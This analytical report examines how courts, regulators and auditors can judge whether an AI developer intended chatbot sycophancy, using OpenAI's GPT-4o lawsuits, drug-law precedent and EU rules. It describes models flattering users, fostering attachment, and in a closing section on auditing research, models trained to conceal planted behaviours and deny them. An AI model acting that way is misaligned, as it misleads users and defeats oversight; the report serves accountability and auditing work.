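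A company deserves credit for disclosing facts that it could have hidden, such as a warning from its own testers. It deserves much less for saying that it meant well, because it could say that whether or not it was true. The credit should also apply mainly to the first incident. Once OpenAI had explained in May 2025 that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers, it couldn't present the same effect as a surprise in a later model.

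OpenAI's account of the goblins contains far more detail about the cause than its account of the flattery. The company had better tools by 2026 and more time to investigate, but it also had little to lose, since lawsuits over the goblins were unlikely.

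## How courts and regulators decide what a maker intended

A court can force a company to hand over the memos and test results that it leaves out of its public explanations. But many laws don't require anyone to find out what the company wanted. Under some, courts and regulators infer intention from how a maker designs and sells a product. Under others, the maker is liable for a false statement or an unsafe design regardless of what it intended.

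### Objective intent in American drug law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often needs to know a product's intended use to decide whether it is a drug or a medical device. If the agency relied on the maker's word, a company could escape regulation by denying any medical purpose, so it looks for "objective intent". Under the current rule for devices, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), officials can infer this from what the maker says, the product's "design or composition" and the circumstances in which it is distributed. They can also consider whether the maker knows that people use the product for a purpose it doesn't advertise.

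The law firm Sidley lists further kinds of evidence in *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021), including internal documents, directions to sales staff, what consumers want from the product, and claims the company never made in public.

If the FDA's rule were applied to a chatbot, the reward signal would be part of the design, and a memo about daily users would be an internal document. A disavowal by the maker would have no special authority. The comparison is imperfect because the FDA's rule concerns what a product is for, while the dispute over GPT-4o concerns how it behaves. A company can intend people to ask its chatbot for advice without intending the chatbot to flatter them.

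### The tobacco case

The FDA used this approach most ambitiously with cigarettes. In April 1994 the chief executives of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The industry said nicotine was there for taste. In August 1996 the FDA concluded that cigarettes were devices for delivering a drug. Under American law, drugs include articles other than food that are "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", and the agency found that the makers intended nicotine's effects.

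The US Food and Drug Administration relied partly on foreseeability when it decided that tobacco companies intended nicotine's effects on the body. The effects were so widely known, it reasoned, that any maker would have expected them. It also found that most people used tobacco mainly to get those effects, and it examined the companies' own statements, research and actions. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, had written that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". The same company later developed a tobacco plant with about twice the usual amount of nicotine.

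The foreseeability argument is too broad to show what a company aimed at. By the same reasoning, any developer that had read the research on sycophancy would intend the flattery that an approval reward produced, even if it had tried to prevent it. Evidence about consumers has a similar weakness, since people may return to a chatbot for its praise even if the developer didn't want them to. The tobacco plant is much better evidence, because someone had to plan for the extra nicotine. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be a memo in which someone at the company asked for more praise because a test had shown that it kept people coming back. The public record on GPT-4o contains nothing of that kind.

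In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected the FDA's claim to regulate tobacco by five votes to four, without deciding whether the makers intended a drug effect. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, reasoned that the FDA considered cigarettes unsafe and so would have had to ban them if they were drug devices, but Congress had passed several laws on the assumption that they would stay on sale. The companies had argued that a maker intends a drug effect only if it advertises one. The majority assumed, for the sake of argument, that a maker could intend an effect without advertising it. The four dissenters would have accepted the FDA's case.

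Neither side can therefore cite the ruling as authority on how to prove a maker's intentions. In 2009 Congress gave the FDA direct power over tobacco products, so the agency no longer needed to prove that cigarette makers intended a drug effect.

### Whether knowledge is enough

An older version of the FDA's intended-use rule required a maker to provide labelling for an unlisted use if it knew people were using its product that way. Drug and device companies feared that merely learning how doctors used a product could count as intending that use. The FDA proposed deleting the provision in 2015 but kept it in 2017, in a form that FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021) describes as arguably stronger. After an outcry, the agency proposed a new version in 2020 and adopted it largely unchanged in August 2021.

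Under the final text, the FDA won't regard a firm as intending an unapproved new use of an authorised device "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers use it that way. This is much narrower than a general rule that knowledge isn't intention. It covers only products already lawfully on the market and only use by health care providers, and the FDA can still consider a firm's knowledge alongside other evidence.

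The exception makes sense because doctors may lawfully use an approved device in an unapproved way, and the manufacturer doesn't control them. An AI developer can't rely on that argument as easily. No independent professional stands between its training choices and the model's answers, and the developer can change the model when it learns of a problem. Still, the FDA has recognised that a company can know about a result without intending it.

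### Purpose and effect in the EU's AI Act

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, promotional and sales materials, and technical documentation. A provider can therefore largely decide what its product is for, but it can't advertise a companion for lonely people and then rely on a manual that describes an office assistant, because the advertisement counts too. Providers of high-risk systems must also plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers some of what people do outside the stated purpose.

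Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. A regulator can therefore prove a breach without showing that the provider wanted to change anyone's behaviour, and the Act's introductory text adds that the provider need not have intended the harm. The technique must still appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

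Intent still matters to some extent, because the word "purposefully" still describes the technique. A provider could argue that a model that learned flattery from users' clicks wasn't using a purposeful technique. But under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which aren't binding on courts, a system that learns to manipulate from its training data, or because human feedback rewards manipulation, is potentially covered even if nobody meant it to manipulate.

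Most flattery, such as calling a dull question brilliant, would fall outside the ban anyway because it does no significant harm. Praising someone for stopping their medication might do such harm if it led them to stay off it.

### What the suits against OpenAI have to prove

American states have mostly used consumer protection law, which often doesn't require proof of intention. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts, and no court has yet tested its allegations. The main types of claim require Florida to prove very different things about the company's state of mind.

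| Claim | What Florida has to show about OpenAI's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Deceptive practice | Nothing, if a statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer |
| Civil penalty for a wilful violation | It knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive |
| Negligence | Nothing about its wishes, but the harm must have been foreseeable |
| Gross negligence | It consciously disregarded the danger |
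| Design defect | Nothing, if the product was less safe than people expect or its risks outweighed its benefits |
| Fraud | It knew that a statement was false and meant people to rely on it |

None of these claims requires proof that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to flatter anyone. Fraud does require intent, but that intent concerns what the company said about the product. A developer could commit fraud by calling its model safe when it knew otherwise, even if it never wanted the model to flatter people. A developer that made its model flatter people on purpose might avoid a fraud claim by admitting it.

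Under the Florida statute, "wilful" covers a company that should have known better as well as one that meant to do wrong, which is broader than the word's everyday meaning. The Model Penal Code would treat the first case as negligence at most. The penalty is up to $10,000 for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of a million users, the state could claim up to $10 billion without showing that anybody at OpenAI wanted to deceive people.

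Public statements about the suits are usually stronger than the legal claims. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused OpenAI of having "knowingly released" a dangerous product, according to PBS NewsHour's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). In the complaint, his office mostly alleges that the company "knew or should have known", which is easier to prove.

#### The mission as a false statement

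Florida treats OpenAI's mission as a statement to its customers, and alleges that the company gave the public a false assurance by describing safety as a core part of that mission. This claim depends on whether the statement was likely to mislead people, regardless of whether the founders believed in the mission.

A broad mission statement may be poor evidence here too. American courts often dismiss vague boasts as "puffery", meaning sales talk that no reasonable customer would rely on, and a promise to benefit humanity could count as puffery. Florida also cites an OpenAI post claiming that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", which is specific enough for a court to compare with what the product did.

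#### Alleged purpose and the evidence for it

Florida alleges more about OpenAI's motives than most of its claims require. It describes sycophancy as a feature "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations", and says that OpenAI gained training data, subscriptions and a higher valuation from these conversations. It is less certain when discussing teenagers, calling the design reckless at best and wilful at worst.

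Much of the evidence it offers for this purpose is about what ChatGPT did. It cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which the chatbot said yes about ten times as often as no. It also cites the case of Allan Brooks, who came to believe that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86 per cent of its messages and flattered him in 91 per cent. These figures help show that the behaviour was common or severe, but they could be the same whether the company aimed at flattery or overlooked it.

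Florida also alleges that ChatGPT told Brooks he would need a paid subscription to develop his theory, and that he bought one immediately. This looks more like a commercial motive, but a model might suggest an upgrade either because it was trained to sell subscriptions or because the user had reached the limits of the free version.

The state also presents OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update as an admission. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous", but in the same post it called such side effects unintended. A court can accept the admission about the result and reject the claim that it was unintended, though the court would need other evidence of what the company wanted.

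Florida names Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, among the people who used this model "to devastating effect". But he died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the update it later admitted was sycophantic, so that admission can't by itself show what was wrong with the version he used. Earlier versions of GPT-4o may well have been sycophantic too, and Altman's complaint about "the last couple" of updates suggests that at least one was.

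Florida's evidence about the first release of GPT-4o, in May 2024, is more informative about how the company made decisions. The state alleges that OpenAI brought the launch forward to beat Google by a day and cut months of safety testing to a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. If Florida proves this, it will have a serious argument that OpenAI was reckless about safety in general. It would still need to connect the missing tests to flattery, because longer testing could have caught the flattery only if OpenAI had tested for it.

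#### The eight states

On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is again that the company made unfounded safety claims. The states allege that sycophancy and imitation of human feeling show the company working to manipulate users and make them dependent. They also call several of OpenAI's public commitments a façade, including an unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research.

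The number of suits adds little to the evidence about intent, because the eight didn't come from separate investigations. The states share the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in the complaints.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young people and that "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). It also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That counts against the idea that most teenagers are hooked, but the average could be this low even if a small group used ChatGPT heavily. If 95 per cent of teenagers spent five minutes a day on it and the other 5 per cent spent three hours, the average would be just under 14 minutes.

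#### Design defects

A plaintiff who claims a design defect can avoid arguing about motives. Florida alleges that ChatGPT is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, that its dangers outweigh its benefits, and that OpenAI could have offered a useful chatbot without the harmful features. The last allegation resembles Di Nucci's suggestion that people have a duty not to choose the more harmful of two equally good options. If one of OpenAI's final candidate models in April 2025 flattered users less, it would be useful evidence for such a claim, because it would show that OpenAI already had an alternative.

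OpenAI disputes that product liability law applies to ChatGPT. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT isn't a product, much less a defective one. If courts agree, plaintiffs will have to rely more on claims of negligence and false statements, and what the company knew will matter more.

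In May 2025, a federal judge in a case against another chatbot company, Character.AI, declined to accept at that early stage that chatbots' answers were protected speech, Cheddar reports in *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. She also allowed product claims about the app's design to continue. The decision doesn't bind the courts hearing the cases against OpenAI.

#### Raine and the California cases

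Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. They brought design-defect and negligence claims, neither of which requires intent to harm. In November, OpenAI responded that his death resulted at least partly from "misuse" and "unintended use" of the product. It pointed out that its terms forbid such use, and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

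In effect, OpenAI was asking the court to define the intended use by the company's own documents, much as the EU's definition does. Under the FDA's approach, the company's knowledge of how people used the product would also count. OpenAI's terms show that it didn't approve of such conversations, but not whether it expected them.

In October 2025 the parents added an allegation of intentional misconduct. They said OpenAI had twice weakened the rules on suicide in its Model Spec to keep people engaged, both times in the year before their son's death. They said one change replaced a refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction not to end the conversation.

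A change to a written rule is better evidence of intent than a habit the model acquired in training, because someone had to decide on the new wording. The reason for the change can still be disputed. A company might want its model to keep talking because that keeps users, or because ending the conversation could make a suicidal person feel abandoned. Drafts and messages from the time would be the best evidence of the company's reason.

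California courts have grouped many of the private suits into one coordinated proceeding, No. 5431. Lawyers filed four more on the same day as the eight states, according to Bernard and Hendrix, who expect those suits to join the proceeding.

The rulings reported in Florida's case against OpenAI have been about procedure and don't settle what the company intended. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September 2026 because the federal court had no jurisdiction over the consumer protection claims. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida asked later that month for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, but that request doesn't settle the question of intent either.

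### Engagement documents in front of juries

Social media cases have gone further, and they show how jurors can use a company's records. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Zuckerberg had told Congress in 2024 that Meta did not give its teams the goal of maximising the time users spent on its platforms. The plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg aimed to raise that time by more than 10 per cent. Zuckerberg testified that the company had since changed its approach.

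The emails were strong evidence that Meta had once aimed to increase use, and they gave jurors a reason to doubt how the company later described itself. But they weren't evidence that anyone aimed to make users addicted. The same limit applies to the growth target in OpenAI's "Code Orange" memo.

The Los Angeles jury also awarded punitive damages, for which California requires "malice, oppression or fraud". The state's definition of malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety, so a jury can find malice in a company that was reckless but did not wish to do harm. The verdict therefore does not prove that Meta intended to hurt children.

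According to Levy, Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement that ended another trial over teenage addiction and resolved claims by nearly every state. Meta also promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. The amount suggests that Meta took the risk of losing seriously, but it doesn't show which claims Meta thought it might lose, and no jury decided them. A company may settle because its emails look bad or because it can't risk even a small chance of a huge award.

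Investigators are now seeking similar records from OpenAI. On 12 June 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served the company with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, on behalf of the 42 states. Tech Times reports that the subpoena covers internal policies, advertising, sycophancy, retention, and the treatment of children and older people. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively". Neither the subpoena nor OpenAI's response establishes that the company did anything wrong.

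The most useful records may be those that link flattery to money. In Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), three former federal officials suggest asking whether a company ran A/B tests of sycophantic against non-sycophantic behaviour and measured the effect on growth, retention or paid accounts. They also suggest asking whether executives' pay depended on user growth or on how many messages each user sent.

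If OpenAI tested a blunter version against a more flattering one and chose the blunter version, that would support its denial. Choosing the more flattering version to keep users would count heavily against it. Pay linked to messages would be weaker evidence, because it would show a reason to prolong conversations but not whether anyone acted on it.

### The jury that didn't reach OpenAI's mission

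In 2026, a jury heard a suit over OpenAI's founding mission. Elon Musk, a co-founder, accused the company and Sam Altman of abandoning a promise to develop AI as a nonprofit for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI argued that Musk had supported commercial structures while he was there. The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). The judge then dismissed the case.

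The verdict therefore provides no evidence about whether the mission was a binding promise, whether OpenAI broke it, or how much a mission reveals about a company's intentions. It doesn't prove that OpenAI kept to its mission or that missions are worthless.

The trial produced evidence that others have since used. Florida quotes from the private diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who wrote in 2017 that the founders "cannot say we are committed to the non-profit". A private note is better evidence of someone's plans than a public mission statement, because the writer wasn't trying to impress anyone. But this one records one founder's thoughts about how to organise the company, eight years before OpenAI added thumbs-up clicks to GPT-4o's training.

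## Reaching a verdict: intended, accepted, design error or drift

A court can often decide a case without finding out what a company wanted, but people who have to repair a model or decide how far to trust its maker need to know, because the remedy depends on what went wrong. A developer that wanted its model to flatter users has to change its goals. If it rewarded flattery by mistake, it has to change the reward. If the model came to flatter users without anyone deciding anything, the developer has to monitor it better.

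### Five verdicts

| Verdict | What happened | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at | People with power over the decision wanted the behaviour, for itself or as a means | A target or plan that names the behaviour, or efforts to restore it when it faded |
| Foreseen and accepted | They expected it and went ahead for other reasons | A forecast, test result or earlier release that showed the behaviour before they decided |
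| Misspecified | The training signal rewarded it, but the developer wanted something else | Proof that the signal scored it higher, and signs that the developer wanted otherwise |
| Misgeneralised | The signal was correct, but the model behaved differently in new situations | Proof that the signal scored it lower in training, and that it appears mainly in situations training didn't cover |
| Drift proper | Behaviour moved, though nobody chose or approved a change that would move it | Repeated tests against a fixed baseline, and no decision that explains the movement |

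Misspecification and misgeneralisation are both design errors, but the developer can still be at fault for them. A team that suspected its reward would train the model to flatter users, and didn't check, has misspecified the reward recklessly. The grades of intent describe how much the team knew, which is a separate question from the verdict on what went wrong.

The clearest case of acceptance in GPT-4o's history is OpenAI's decision to bring the model back in August 2025, after publishing tests that showed how sycophantic it was. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people might still be using it daily in February 2026. OpenAI may have had good reasons for keeping the model, but it must have expected the model to flatter people.

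Misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the reward in training but diverges from it later, is the hardest verdict to establish. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) concluded that researchers could not yet show conclusively that any supposed example involved such a goal. Behaviour that seems to show a wrong goal may come from a flawed reward (misspecification) or a lack of skill. In GPT-4o's case misspecification is more likely, because OpenAI found that users' clicks can favour agreeable answers.

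In its March 2026 post, OpenAI attributes departures from the Model Spec to training that lags behind the text, inadvertently teaches the wrong behaviour, misses unusual situations or generalises badly. The list doesn't cover cases where staff suspected a problem before a release and the company went ahead anyway, so anyone who used only these four explanations would never conclude that OpenAI had accepted a behaviour.

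### Which evidence should decide

One view is that a published specification settles what the developer intended, so any departure from it is an error. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) describes a specification as a baseline that developers use to identify problematic deviations, and gives OpenAI's withdrawal of the April update as an example.

The advantage of this view is that anyone can check the text. But it implies that a company can never intend what it has forbidden in writing. If managers banned flattery in public and ordered more of it in private, the flattery would still count as an error. Chan avoids this problem by treating the specification as incomplete, and suggests that regulators also look for intentions in a developer's advertisements, the tests it runs and how it filters training data. For instance, a developer that tests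 for sycophancy probably doesn't want its models to be sycophantic.

Many developers also publish little text to check. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an earlier survey in which 12 of 14 developers disclosed which behaviours they permit, restrict and prohibit, but few published detailed specifications.

The reward a developer chose can't by itself show whether the developer intended the result. Many critics of OpenAI argue from its training choices that the model simply did what its maker trained it to do, but that is equally true of every misspecified reward, including those whose results appalled the people who chose them. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, the reward produced needless goodbyes that nobody wanted. Han and colleagues also noticed that their heart-predicting model sometimes penalised proper refusals, because users seldom like being refused. They tried filtering the data,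 saw only marginal improvement, and left most of it in, relying on a separate safety reward to limit the damage. Both effects came from the same reward, and only the record of what the team knew shows that the goodbyes were a misspecification and the pressure against refusals was a known risk the team accepted, with a safeguard.

A later disavowal carries some authority, because people often learn what they want only when they see a result. A team that had never thought about flattery might look at HH, the April version, and sincerely conclude that it hadn't intended the flattery. But a judgement formed in May can't have guided a decision made in April. The disavowal is more useful as a baseline for later releases, because the company can no longer call the behaviour acceptable.

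Some people would ignore intent and ask only how much harm the model did and who could have prevented it. Flattery harms a person in a delusional state just as much if the developer meant well, and the developer controls the training whatever its motives. Answering those two questions is usually enough to decide whether to withdraw a model or who should pay for the damage.

Harm and control are less useful for predicting what a company will do next. Two companies might release equally flattering models, one because it misread its users' clicks and the other because it wanted to keep its users. If both had a reliable test for flattery, the first would probably use it to reduce flattery, while the second could use it to find the amount that keeps the most users. An outsider who looked only at harm and control would have no reason to treat the two companies differently.

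It seems best to judge each decision by what the people who made it knew and wanted, and to treat specifications, rewards and denials as evidence of both. That way, no single kind of evidence settles the verdict by definition.

### A worked example: releasing HH

We can combine such evidence using Bayes' rule. We start with a probability for each explanation, multiply it by how likely each fact would be if that explanation were true, and rescale the results so that they add up to 100 per cent. The probabilities below are invented.

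When OpenAI released HH, it may have aimed for more flattery, expected and accepted it, suspected a serious risk and gone ahead without checking, or been surprised by the flattery. In either of the last two cases, the flattery would be a design error.

| Fact | If aimed | If accepted | If gambled | If surprised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had a rule against flattery | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Added an approval reward | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
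| Released despite testers' doubts | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Withdrew the model within days | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Went back to a version that also flattered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The rule has similar values throughout because nearly any company would publish one. The last row assumes the company has already decided to withdraw HH, and its values are close together because the previous version was the obvious replacement in an emergency. The next table shows how the probabilities change as we add each fact.

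| After adding | Aimed | Accepted | Gambled | Surprised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| Rule against flattery | 9% | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| Approval reward | 12% | 21% | 36% | 31% |
| Testers' doubts | 16% | 28% | 41% | 14% |
| Quick withdrawal | 12% | 25% | 47% | 16% |
| Earlier flattering version | 13% | 27% | 45% | 15% |

The decision to override the testers matters most, because it halves the probability that OpenAI was surprised. It is also the least certain fact, since the accounts disagree about whether testers had only a vague feeling or named the problem. If the feeling was vague, a surprised company might easily have ignored it, so we could change that row to 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. If staff had told the decision-makers that HH was sycophantic, surprise would be very unlikely, and the row might be 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.02.

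| What the testers reported | Aimed | Accepted | Gambled | Surprised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague unease | 10% | 21% | 41% | 28% |
| Sycophancy by name | 18% | 36% | 44% | 2% |

Gambling remains the most likely explanation in both cases. But the total for a design error falls from 69 to 46 per cent, so the dated Slack messages could change the verdict.

The five facts are very weak evidence of whether OpenAI aimed at flattery, so people who disagree about that can go on disagreeing after seeing them. Multiplying the five numbers in each column of the first table gives about 0.23 for aiming, 0.24 for accepting and 0.23 for gambling, but only 0.08 for surprise. Someone who initially thought it 30 per cent likely that OpenAI wanted flattery, and reduced the other explanations in proportion, would end at 37 per cent.

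A single document could change the estimate much more. If a memo asking for more praise because praise kept users had a 30 per cent chance of turning up if OpenAI aimed at flattery, and a 1 per cent chance otherwise, finding one would raise the probability that OpenAI aimed at flattery from 13 to about 82 per cent. The absence of a published memo is only weak evidence against that aim, because outsiders haven't searched the company's files.

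The calculation also treats the facts as independent evidence. If OpenAI added the reward and overrode the testers because the same managers trusted user data too much, counting both facts at full weight overstates the evidence.

OpenAI's other decisions need their own verdicts. The choice of reward best fits misspecification, given the rule against sycophancy and the lack of any record that someone wanted the reward to produce flattery. The return to GG, the March version, fits acceptance better, because Altman had by then made a complaint about sycophancy that also covered GG.

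### How the baseline changes the amount of drift

The verdicts also affect measurement, because we have to choose which version of the model's behaviour to measure from. In an invented example, a specification tolerates flattery in 5 per cent of test answers, the previous release flattered in 20 per cent, and the new one flatters in 30 per cent.

| Baseline | Drift in the new release | Drift after going back to the previous release |
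|---|---|---|
| Specification's target (5%) | 25 points | 15 points |
| Previous release (20%) | 10 points | None |
| New release, once approved (30%) | None | 10 points down |

All of these figures are accurate, but they measure different things. The 25 points are the gap between the model's behaviour and what the developer promised, and the 10 points are the effect of the update. The approved release is a useful baseline for detecting changes after launch, but not for detecting problems that were already there at launch. A company that reverts to the previous release can truthfully report that it has removed all the drift since that release, even though 15 points of unwanted flattery remain.

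Actual specifications rarely give a rate. OpenAI's rule, which Chan quotes, is "Don't be sycophantic", and no chatbot manages that every time, so somebody has to decide how much failure is tolerable. If the developer decides after seeing the results, and settles on 25 per cent, drift from the specification falls from 25 points to 5 even though the model's answers haven't changed.

The average rate of a behaviour can also change while the model stays the same. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "drift" for changes in the world around a system, some of which the system itself causes. For example, a chatbot might flatter people in 10 per cent of everyday conversations and 50 per cent of those about personal problems. If personal conversations grow from 10 to 30 per cent of its use, its overall rate of flattery rises from 14 to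 22 per cent. Something like this may have happened to ChatGPT, since OpenAI had noticed people using it more for deeply personal advice. Such a rise counts as drift if nobody encouraged the new use, but only until the developer notices the rise and decides whether to act.

### When the model keeps learning from its users

A model that updates itself continually on live feedback is harder to judge. The developer chose the system of feedback and updates, but may never have looked at most of the changes it produced.

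Meta's BlenderBot 3, a chatbot released in August 2022, was an early example of a product built to improve through user feedback. Users could flag answers that were biased, inappropriate or out of context, and Meta could use these reports in later updates. Gilbert and colleagues worked with its designers to document the system. They thought it raised questions including how often Meta would retrain the model, what answers would lead the designers to take it offline, and who could veto its public operation.

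Learning from live feedback can make a model safer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reports that when developers train a reward model once and then freeze it, the system trained with it learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. With fresh feedback, users can spot the exploitation and correct it. This works well for goodbyes that annoy people but badly for flattery, because the users who are supposed to correct it may be enjoying it.

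Slow changes are also easy to miss. Suppose the rate of flattery starts at 20 per cent and rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, and an alarm goes off if a version differs by more than 3 points from the previous day's version. After 100 days the rate has reached 30 per cent without setting off the alarm. If the developer had compared each version with a saved copy from the first day, the alarm would have gone off after about a month.

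If the developer rewarded approval, calling this drift proper would be too generous. The developer didn't choose each change, but it chose the reward, the pace of the updates and what the software could change without permission, and it had good reason to expect more flattery. If it wanted accurate answers, the rise in flattery is a misspecification. Once staff see the rise and let the updates continue, it becomes acceptance. Drift proper would be a change that the developer had no reason to expect. For example, if teenagers began sending hearts sarcastically, the same signal would start to reward answers that they found ridiculous.

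### Writing down what to expect before release

A developer that can choose its baseline after an incident can explain away almost any drift. It can revise the specification, compare the model with a worse version, or reinterpret a vague aim. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement", which leaves the company free to decide afterwards which engagement was healthy. OpenAI argues that publishing its rules constrains it, because any change then has to be explicit. Publication does constrain changes to the Model Spec, but the document doesn't record what staff expected from a particular reward.

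After the April incident, OpenAI wrote that it had expected "a fairly subtle update". That may well be true, but a forecast dated before the release would be much better evidence. The company also promised to include known limitations when it announces future updates, which would put part of its expectations on record before anyone complains.

The Reward Report, a template from Gilbert and colleagues, goes further. Developers write down what the system is for, which measures are part of the reward and why they chose them. They also list measures that they use to tune the system but leave out of the reward. In OpenAI's case, that list should have included return visits, if staff used them to choose between versions. Other entries cover known ways similar systems have gone wrong, how the developers set the weights, and which events would force a review. Developers can still change their minds,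 but a changelog records each later change and the reason for it.

A cautious lawyer could defeat this by listing every conceivable fault in every report. A numerical forecast is harder to evade. Suppose a developer writes that it expects flattery in 18 to 22 per cent of answers on a named test, and the finished model flatters in 30 per cent. The forecast supports the developer's claim that the reward's effect surprised it. But if the developer saw the result and released the model anyway, it accepted the flattery.

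Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving regulators a report on each of their most powerful models before putting it on the market. The report must include the model's system prompt and a specification of how the company intends the model to behave. In Chan's reading, a company can't avoid this requirement by claiming to have no intentions. The European Commission's powers to demand information and access to models were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

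The Code is unlikely to settle many arguments about flattery. Chan argues that the specification has to cover only behaviour that significantly affects systemic risks, such as loss of control over AI, which would exclude much everyday flattery. The report also goes to the EU's AI Office, so users may never see it. Public disclosure is improving slowly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates developers partly on whether they disclose the response characteristics they want, but a company can disclose that it wants honest answers without revealing that it rewards clicks.

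Companies also have a reason to keep such records vague, because a precise record can help someone sue them. *SpecEval* notes the same problem for specifications. One compromise would be to deposit the full record with an outside body and publish only its digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the document. The company could then keep its reward weights private until an incident gave investigators a reason to ask for them, and nobody could rewrite its expectations unnoticed in the meantime.

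### Auditing for objectives nobody wrote down

Developers may miss an objective or deliberately leave it out of their records, so researchers have been developing ways to find such objectives. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary conversation, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool, which had another model write many varied passages for the investigated model to complete.

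The results are more encouraging for the behaviours relevant to this report. The investigator reliably found models that flattered users or tried to make them emotionally attached, because these models did so in ordinary answers. It had more trouble with models that deferred to users who were wrong, identifying them in only 17 of 64 attempts. With summaries from an automated testing program, it identified them in 41.

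Models that behave differently with different people are harder to catch. One type of model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by talking to the model. When a tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, it wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then found the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on two versions of the model. An auditor looking for flattery that affects only lonely or suggestible users would face a similar difficulty.

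These models may be easier to audit than commercial ones. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with narrow extra training, which can leave clearer traces than behaviour learned gradually from millions of clicks. Even so, the average success rate across all tools was only 22 per cent on the hardest-to-audit group, so a clean result should offer little reassurance.

Another approach compares a model's internal activity with that of other models to find what is unusual about it. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) tested this on two models with planted objectives, such as promoting a fictional brand of dessert. In tests, suppressing the internal features the method singled out eliminated the planted behaviour. But by design, the comparison models didn't share these objectives. If every major chatbot has learned to flatter, flattery may not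 look unusual, and a method like this could miss it.

An audit can show that a model seeks its users' attachment, but not whether anyone wanted it to. A record of the developer's goals and forecasts, made before release, would help settle that. If the developer listed attachment as a goal, it intended the behaviour, and if it forecast attachment as a side effect, it accepted the behaviour. If attachment isn't in the record, either staff failed to foresee it or somebody left it out, and investigators would need the company's internal messages to find out which.
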